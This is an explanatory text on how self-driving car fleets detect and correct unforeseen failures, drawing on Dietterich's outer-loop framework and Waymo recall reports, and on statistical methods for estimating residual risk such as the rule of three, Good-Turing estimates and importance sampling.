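For a new type of vehicle, the loop runs roughly like this:

1. A novelty alarm, a near miss, a collision or a complaint draws attention to the vehicle.
2. Engineers work out what is new about it and which components handled it badly.
3. They collect recordings of it, and keep some of them for testing.
4. They retrain the perception components and change the planner to suit the new vehicle.
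5. A separate team tests the new version.
6. The company releases it to the fleet.

Software can raise alarms and help prepare training data, but Dietterich observed in 2025 that only people detect new disturbances to a system's safety and correct for them.

The second step largely determines how hard the rest will be. Dietterich counts a new category of object as an easy case, because engineers can collect pictures of it and retrain the classifier. The one-wheeled board is mostly this kind of case. A new hazard is harder because engineers must first find out under what conditions it occurs, and may then need new variables or sensors to describe it. For the sliding car, they would have to add sideways speed to the planner's model of a vehicle. More pictures of the car wouldn't help, because the classifier already labels it correctly.

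To find the component at fault, engineers need a causal model of their system, including what information each part passes on. In the example, the lidar may have recorded the sideways movement and the path predictor may have failed to use it. Retraining the lidar software would then not fix the fault.

### Near misses as early evidence

A near miss is an event that almost caused harm. Dietterich recommends that organisations track how many anomalies and near misses they detect, because these can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Suppose one in 20 encounters with a sliding car ends in a collision. There is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that the first five encounters all end without one, so a fleet that records near misses will probably have several to study before its first crash.

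Some near misses are easy to detect. During design, engineers put a safety margin around each known hazard, such as requiring a car to stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, cyclists and stationary obstacles. The car can record every time it enters a margin or brakes or steers unusually hard. The hazard is known, but the cause may be new. If another car slides out and stops half a metre away, the software records an ordinary breach of the margin, and the engineer who watches the recording discovers a vehicle that nobody had listed as a possible cause.

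Other near misses leave no such record. In Dietterich's example, a pedestrian sees the automated car coming and jumps out of the way. The car passes more than 2 metres from the pedestrian, so its software detects no problem. If the pedestrian hadn't jumped, the car would have come within that distance or hit them. Dietterich calls this a counterfactual near miss, because detecting it requires working out what would have happened otherwise.

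### What a causal model has to compute

Dietterich proposes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality as the basis for this calculation. Let $D$ be the smallest distance in metres between the car and the pedestrian. Let $J$ be 1 if the pedestrian jumps back and 0 if not, and let $u$ stand for the circumstances that the jump doesn't affect, such as the pedestrian's earlier speed and direction. An ordinary breach of the margin is a recorded distance below 2. A counterfactual near miss satisfies two conditions:

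$$D_{J=1}(u) \ge 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_{J=0}(u) < 2$$

The car measured the first distance, but the second must be computed because the event never happened. Pearl's method does this in three steps. The model estimates $u$ from the recording, replaces the jump with continued walking, and reruns the event, updating everything the change affects.

For example, a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a place 20 metres ahead where a pedestrian is about to cross. The pedestrian is 3 metres from the car's path and walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second. After one second the pedestrian notices the car and jumps back a metre, and the car passes about 2.5 metres away. If the pedestrian had kept walking, they would have reached the edge of the car's path just as the car arrived.

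The car might have braked in that case, so the model also has to simulate the planner's response. If the planner had reacted when the pedestrian failed to stop, and the car had braked at 5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, the car would have reached the crossing point about a tenth of a second later than it actually did. It would still have been moving at 7 metres per second (25 km/h), with the pedestrian about 13 centimetres inside its path, so the jump prevented a collision.

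Estimating $u$ is the weak point because the recording doesn't show whether the pedestrian would have stopped anyway. The model can only give a probability, perhaps based on what other pedestrians did in similar positions. Engineers also have to decide which actions to remove. People adjust to cars all the time, so the list of near misses would be useless if it counted everyone who waits at the kerb as having escaped a collision.

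The causal model can also miss the same things as the planner. If it classifies the rider of a one-wheeled board as a pedestrian, it may calculate that the rider would never have reached the car's path. A cruder method avoids some of these errors by saving every recording in which someone near the car suddenly jumps, swerves or brakes, and having a person review it. In 2024 Dietterich still listed counterfactual hazards as a subject for future research.

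### A pickup truck towed at an angle

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had a failure in 2023 that resembles the example of the sliding car. It reported the events to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight ahead in a turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and nobody was injured.

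Waymo's software could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle instead of following behind the tow truck. The company called such encounters exceptionally rare. Its filing doesn't explain the wrong prediction or mention whether engineers had considered this way of towing, so readers can't tell whether the case was an unknown unknown.

The problem was easy to notice because it had caused two collisions. Waymo's field safety staff took over, and engineers wrote an update outside the usual schedule. The company began installing it nine days after the collisions and later recalled the old software on 444 cars. Highways News' *Waymo issues driverless recall after double collision with lorry* reports Waymo's statement that its taxi service was not interrupted.

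An update within nine days is fast for a company, but the second car hit the pickup minutes after the first. Dietterich asks which repairs an AI system could safely make by itself, and suggests adding a new hazard region to the path planner. After the first collision, for instance, software could have sent every nearby car an instruction to stay well away from that tow truck. Nobody would need to understand why the prediction failed, and the instruction would be easy to withdraw if the alarm turned out to be false.

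### School buses and a faulty update

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus, then drove past it while the lights were still flashing.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of school buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The old feature and the new one had interacted to cause the failure. Every update that the outer loop produces carries this risk, so the team testing a repair has to retest behaviour that used to work.

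Waymo found the first known case through field monitoring and dates it to 22 September. In October its engineers investigated why such events were becoming more frequent. People outside the company noticed too. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* describes a video that an Atlanta television station broadcast in September and a letter from the Austin school district. NHTSA opened an investigation in October in response to a media report.

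After the repair, the cars no longer gave "don't block the bus" priority over "stay stopped". Waymo installed the repair between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall in December. By then, it had declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend its service in school districts, because it believed the repair was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

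Waymo's software repair may not have fixed the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether it had, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said that every car had the new software.

It takes time to learn from driving on public roads whether a repair works. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the original failure over 51 days, or about one every four days. If citations come at random and the repair had changed nothing, a week without any would still have a 19% chance of occurring, and two weeks a 4% chance. For the towed pickup, engineers had evidence from only one truck, so they would learn very little from months without another collision. They have to rely on simulations and staged tests.

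### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with construction zones lasted longer. The company reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a slip road and entered freeway construction zones six times in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. They had failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

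Waymo restricted freeway driving again and prepared a broader repair. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. In a separate incident, a car drove onto the hard shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has dealt with the problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public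 Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson, who said the latest incidents had followed the corrective measures taken after May. Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide and issued a recall covering 4,488 cars, but by 30 November it had no final repair.

Cones and closed lanes belong in any list of motorway scenarios, so these cases aren't unknown unknowns, but they show why the second step of the loop is difficult. After April, engineers could have described the failure as "the car misses signs on slip roads" or as "the car doesn't treat a closed road as closed". The first description is more precise, but a repair based on it would not have covered the cones in May. The public record doesn't show how Waymo's engineers described the problem or why the June repair fell short.

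A second recall in November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) mentions a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. Both the officer and the signals were familiar, but the interruption seems to have caused the software to fail. Dietterich counts a new type of occlusion among the harder cases. Engineers may have to make the car more cautious when its view is blocked, or add a sensor that the obstruction doesn't affect.

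### Protection while engineers work

The time between noticing a failure and repairing the whole fleet varied from about a month to more than two months in the completed cases:

| Failure | First case on record | Restrictions in the meantime | Whole fleet repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | None mentioned | After 32 days |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None mentioned | After 56 days |
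| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Limits on freeway driving for part of the time | After 79 days |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Some roads and weather excluded the same day | Final repair still in development on 6 May |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | No freeway driving from mid-November | No final repair by 30 November |

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that an empty car came to deep water on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected the water and slowed down, but it didn't stop. A better novelty detector would have made no difference, because the car's response was wrong.

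Waymo could act on the same day because shrinking the operational domain requires no retraining. It used weather data and maps to keep its cars away from fast roads likely to flood. This works when engineers know where and when a hazard occurs. A badly towed truck can turn up on any road at any hour, so the company's only quick options were to make all its cars more cautious or to take them off the road. Safeguards such as the safety envelope and the fallback still operate in the meantime, but they did not prevent the failure the first time.

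### Organisations that expect surprises

The outer loop depends on people whose work has little to do with neural networks. Dietterich adopts Nancy Leveson's view of safety as a control problem, in which the task is to keep a system safe despite disturbances such as new kinds of vehicle, budget cuts and staff reductions. The car's software is the innermost controller. The other controllers, from the inside out, are the driver or safety monitor, the team that updates the system and the government regulators, and each can correct what the level below has missed. California's ban is an example of regulators acting when updates had not been enough.

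However, a controller needs feedback, and NHTSA began its school-bus investigation because of a news report. In the webinar that Frueh describes, committee member Jonathan How called for openness about safety incidents, including near misses. Regulators and rival companies could then learn from events that never make the news.

Dietterich also draws on research into high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few accidents. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described what these organisations have in common. Their staff assume that the system can fail in ways nobody has seen yet, and they treat a near miss as a symptom of a fault in the system. They are slow to accept simple explanations, so they would not dismiss the collisions in Phoenix as the tow driver's mistake, even though the driver was in the wrong lane. They also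 watch operations constantly and practise recovering from errors. In a crisis, whoever can solve the problem takes charge, regardless of rank.

This research mostly examines organisations that already had good records, so it is hard to know how much these habits contributed to those records, or whether a taxi company that adopted them would have fewer accidents.

The safety researcher David Woods calls a resilient organisation "poised to adapt". He argues that surprises often don't show up through the usual sensors and channels of communication, so organisations have to practise dealing with them. Dietterich applies this to engineering by proposing that a company keep its entire design process on standby. When the sliding car appears, engineers can go back to the decision to describe vehicles without a sideways speed, change it, and repeat the later steps. If the original team has left and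 nobody maintains the simulator, the engineers are more likely to add a special rule for that one model of car. Keeping the process ready costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so it is an obvious target for budget cuts, which Leveson's theory counts as disturbances.

### Events that never enter the loop

Engineers can repair a failure only after something signals that it happened, and some failures give no signal. Suppose a self-driving car labels the rider of a one-wheeled board a pedestrian with high confidence and happens to leave enough room. No alarm sounds, the car stays outside the safety margin, and the rider has no reason to complain. The recording looks like thousands of others, and the company may delete it. The same error can go unnoticed every day until a rider crosses at full speed just in front of a car.

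Reviewing random recordings can find some of these events, but only slowly. If a board appears in one of every 10,000 hours of driving, reviewers who watch 1,000 random hours have less than a 10% chance of seeing one. They would need to watch about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Companies can also search stored recordings again each time they get a better foundation model, which may recognise boards that the old one misclassified as pedestrians. Neither method would reveal the slippery asphalt coating, because the camera never recorded its ultraviolet reflection.

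The number of reported near misses can mislead managers. If it falls by half, the cars may have become safer, or the detectors may have become worse at detecting near misses. One way to tell the difference is to stage near misses on a test track and count how many the system reports.

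## Estimating the risk that remains

A company that wants to run automated cars needs to estimate how much harm will be caused by failures that nobody has listed. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 requires car makers to determine how much rare cases add to the remaining risk, even though nobody can anticipate every such case. It's possible to estimate a risk without listing every case, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. But insurers can use records of many past fires, while a car maker may have had no deaths on which to base an estimate.

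### Driving without a failure

The simplest evidence is a long period in which nothing goes wrong. If the chance of a death in any one hour is $p$, and the hours are independent, the chance of $n$ hours without a death is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials, each with failure probability $p$, falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. If the true failure rate were above $3/n$, a run of $n$ trials without a failure would therefore occur less than 5% of the time. After such a run, statisticians treat $3/n$ as an upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, and call this the rule of three.

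Dietterich sets a limit of one death per 100 million hours for the automated lorry. To show that it meets this limit, its makers need 300 million hours without a death, which would take 10,000 lorries driving day and night about 3.4 years. If one death occurs, they need about 474 million hours instead. This test doesn't require a list of hazards, because a death counts whether or not anybody foresaw its cause.

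A later mailing-list discussion, *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes a similar calculation made in 2016 by the research organisation RAND. To show that they match a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure. A fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. *how safe is tesla autopilot* (2016) applies the same reasoning to Tesla, which compared 130 million miles driven with Autopilot to an average of one death per 94 million miles in other cars. Tesla would have needed 282 million miles without a death to show that Autopilot was at least as safe.

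All these figures assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) objects that every software update and every change on the roads may invalidate earlier experience. If a fleet of 10,000 cars drives around the clock and gets new software every week, each version accumulates 1.68 million hours. From those hours alone, the rule of three shows only that the version causes less than one death per 560,000 hours.

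Engineers already have some confidence in each new version before they test it, however. Another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* proposes calculating how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose they are 90% sure that the system causes one death in a billion hours, and think there is a 10% chance that it causes one in a million. At the higher rate, three million hours without a death would have only a 5% chance of happening, so their confidence in the lower rate rises to 99.4%. The expected rate is then about 0.65 deaths in 100 million hours, which meets Dietterich's limit after a hundredth of the driving. But if they had been only 50% sure at the start, the expected rate would be about 4.9 deaths in 100 million hours. The result depends heavily on the initial confidence, which comes largely from analysing hazards that the engineers know about.

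### The rate of surprises

Deaths are rare, but surprises may be common enough to count. Suppose reviewers pick 10,000 road users at random from a fleet's recordings and sort them by type. Most are cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, but 25 types appear only once, such as a horse-drawn carriage or a person on stilts. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next road user is of a type not yet in the collection:

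$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{25}{10{,}000} = 0.25\%$$

Here $N_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of observations. If one of the 10,000 road users is removed at random, there is a 0.25% chance that it is one of the 25 whose type does not occur among the other 9,999. The next road user observed has about the same chance of being a type not found among the 10,000. With only 25 such types the estimate is rough, and the true chance could easily be 0.15% or 0.35%.

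A car that meets 1,000 road users an hour would meet two or three of an unseen type in that time. Most of these encounters would be harmless. The death rate would stay within one per 100 million hours only if at most one in 250 million of these encounters were fatal. The Good-Turing estimate gives the number of encounters with unseen types, but engineers need other evidence to judge how dangerous they are.

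The estimate also doesn't show how many types are missing. Suppose that on one road the missing 0.25% consists of 25 types, each making up one in 10,000 road users. On another road it consists of 25,000 types, each making up one in 10 million. Engineers observe 50,000 more road users on each road and train the system on every new type they find. They find nearly all of the 25 types on the first road, and surprises there almost stop. On the second road they find only about 125 of the 25,000, so the chance of a surprise falls from 0.25% to 0.249%.

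Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that real traffic is like the road with 25,000 missing types. Each rare event is so unlikely that the training data probably don't include it, but there are so many that their combined risk matters. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) had already warned that car makers might therefore never reach acceptable safety by test-driving cars and fixing failures as they occur. Engineers can check for signs of this by repeating the count every year. If surprises hardly become rarer even though the engineers keep training on new types, many rare types are probably still missing.

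The count depends on what the reviewers treat as a type. Koopman compares a person resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign with a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. In the first case, a car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. In the second, it must wait until the worker turns the sign round. Reviewers who classify individual objects will find nothing new in the second scene, because both contain a person, a pole and a sign. If they classify whole situations instead, they will find many more types that occur only once, and so a higher rate of surprises.

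Neither group will count the slippery asphalt coating, because it looks ordinary in the recordings. The formula also assumes that the next road user comes from the same traffic as the first 10,000, so it doesn't account for a vehicle that goes on sale next year.

### Simulating rare failures

In a simulator, engineers can make dangerous situations more common than they are on the road and correct for this afterwards. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ on the road, $q(x)$ the probability with which the engineers simulate it, and $f(x)$ equal 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. After $n$ simulations, the estimated failure probability is

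$$\hat{P}(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, f(x_i)$$

This method is called importance sampling. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is extremely close, and engineers simulate 1,000 cut-ins, half of them extremely close. Each extremely close cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 100 of these end in a collision and none of the others do, the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or one collision in 50,000 cut-ins. If the engineers simulated extremely close cut-ins only as often as they naturally occur, they would need about 50,000 simulations to see one collision.

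The 500 ordinary cut-ins are a weak point in this estimate. By the rule of three, 500 cut-ins without a collision show only that fewer than 0.6% of ordinary cut-ins end in one, and 0.6% is 300 times the estimate. The engineers need some other reason to believe that ordinary cut-ins are safe.

Dietterich recommends importance sampling for systems whose engineers have collected extra examples of rare cases. The training data then no longer reflect how often each case occurs, so the frequencies have to come from a separate model of normal operation, which includes how other road users behave.

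In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues used the method on a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. They generated the images with a flight simulator, varying the angle of descent from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. They assumed that angles are normally distributed around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and that the aircraft needs the detector more often close to the runway. They counted an image as a failure if the network missed the runway.

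The researchers didn't know where the failures were, so they fitted a surrogate model to the results and updated it after each round. Each round tested three new images: one where the surrogate's prediction was uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. After 333 rounds, the network had failed on 571 of 999 images. If the researchers had drawn the images at their assumed natural frequencies, they would have expected about six failures.

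Moss and colleagues estimated that the detector misses the runway with a probability of 0.0058, or in about one image in 170. This isn't the probability of a crash. To make the estimate, they laid a grid of 500 by 500 points over the angles and distances and used the surrogate to predict which points were failures. The estimate is the share of the total probability that falls on those points. Nobody knows the true value for the runway detector, but on three artificial problems with known answers, the method was off by less than 1% of the true value.

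Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends largely on the assumed frequencies, and they recommend learning these from flight data. For example, suppose a detector fails only when the angle is above 4.5 degrees. With a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, this happens in 0.13% of cases. If the real standard deviation is 0.75 degrees, it happens in 2.3% of cases, about 17 times as often.

Engineers could add weather, time of day and other airports to the simulation, as the researchers suggest. But a grid of ten variables with 500 steps each would have about $10^{27}$ points, so they would need another way to choose points. The simulation would also still cover only the conditions they had thought to include. If they leave vehicles that slide sideways out of the traffic model, the assumed frequency of such vehicles is zero, and the estimate includes no collisions with them.

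### Novelties held back for testing

Engineers also need to know how often the novelty detector will miss something new. The National Academies committee suggests estimating this by testing the detector on held-back novelties and extending the resulting learning curve.

Suppose a team has photographs of 80 unusual kinds of road user and holds back 30 of those kinds for testing. When the team trains the detector on five of the other kinds, it misses 40% of the test photographs, and when the team trains it on 20, it misses 20%. If the miss rate keeps halving whenever the number of kinds quadruples, it will be about 13% with 50 kinds and 10% with all 80. But once the team has trained on all 80, it has no unseen kinds left to check the 10% figure against.

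The team may have 1,000 photographs of each test kind, but the sample contains only 30 kinds. Even if the detector caught all 30, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of future kinds it misses at about 10%.

According to the National Academies committee, the validity of such estimates "depends critically" on the known novelties being representative of future ones, which nobody can test before deployment. The estimates are probably too optimistic, because people tend to notice and photograph things that look strange, and detectors do best on those. A vehicle that looks ordinary but can slide sideways is unlikely to be among the 80. The choice of test novelties can make a very large difference, as the earlier benchmark results for unfamiliar plants and close lookalikes showed.

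After deployment, engineers can start to check the assumption. Suppose complaints, crash reports and reviews of recordings reveal 20 new kinds of road user in the first year, and the detector missed nine of them. If the true miss rate were 10%, nine or more misses would occur less than once in 1,000 such years, so the team would know its test novelties had been too easy. The 20 kinds have to come from sources other than the detector, because it raises no alarm for the ones it misses.

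### What a large operating record adds

Once a fleet has driven far enough, its owner can count crashes instead of predicting them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Its cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance, a reduction of 95%.

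The figures for human drivers come from police reports in the same cities. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%.

An independent study reached a similar result with older data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. If the researchers had counted 30 more crashes as serious enough to report, the reduction would have been about 53%. *Waymo's driverless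 cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) gives an 81% reduction for injury crashes alone, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

Waymo supplied the mileage for the study, so the study isn't fully independent of the company. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for them. Results for individual cities also vary a lot. In the IIHS study, the reduction was 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix, whereas in Waymo's analysis of injury crashes, San Francisco had the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash.

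Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people on these streets than human drivers would have. The count includes crashes with causes that nobody foresaw, which a simulation would miss. However, Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison, and its cities get little or no snow.

The company also considers the distance, 271.3 million miles, too short to judge deaths separately. This is just below RAND's 275 million miles, which would be enough only if none of the crashes had been fatal. At an average of 25 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. Even without a death, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the death rate of one per 3.6 million hours, about 28 times the rate that Dietterich allows the lorry.

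The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo says that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes for a useful comparison, and it uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion that Koopman joined draws the same distinction for aircraft. Most large airliners have turned out to have low accident rates, but regulators have to judge whether a new type will have one before it carries passengers.

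### Failures that affect a whole fleet

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but the cars in a fleet share software, so one fault can affect many of them at once. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and has injury crashes at Waymo's rate. It would have 134 a year, compared with 754 for human drivers over the same distance. Suppose also that once every ten years, on average, a faulty update causes 500 injury crashes in a single day. The long-run average would rise to 184 a year, which is still 76% below the human figure. Yet there is a 74% chance that three years of records would include no such day.

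Driving more miles hardly helps to rule out such a day. If an event affects the whole fleet at once, $n$ in the rule of three is the number of years or updates, so three years without one show only that such events happen less than once a year. Doubling the number of cars doubles the miles but leaves $n$ unchanged.

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first. If 100 cars drive around the clock for a week without a crash, they accumulate 16,800 hours, enough to rule out a crash rate above one in 5,600 hours. But a trial during the school holidays would probably not reveal a failure that occurs only around school buses.

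Events unrelated to updates can also affect a whole fleet. Koopman gives the example of a power cut that leaves many cars needing help from remote staff at the same time. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars, each car asks for help once every 20 hours, and each request takes two minutes. Five assistants can handle the average load. But if a power cut switches off the traffic lights and 1,000 cars ask for help at once, even ten assistants need more than three hours to answer them all.
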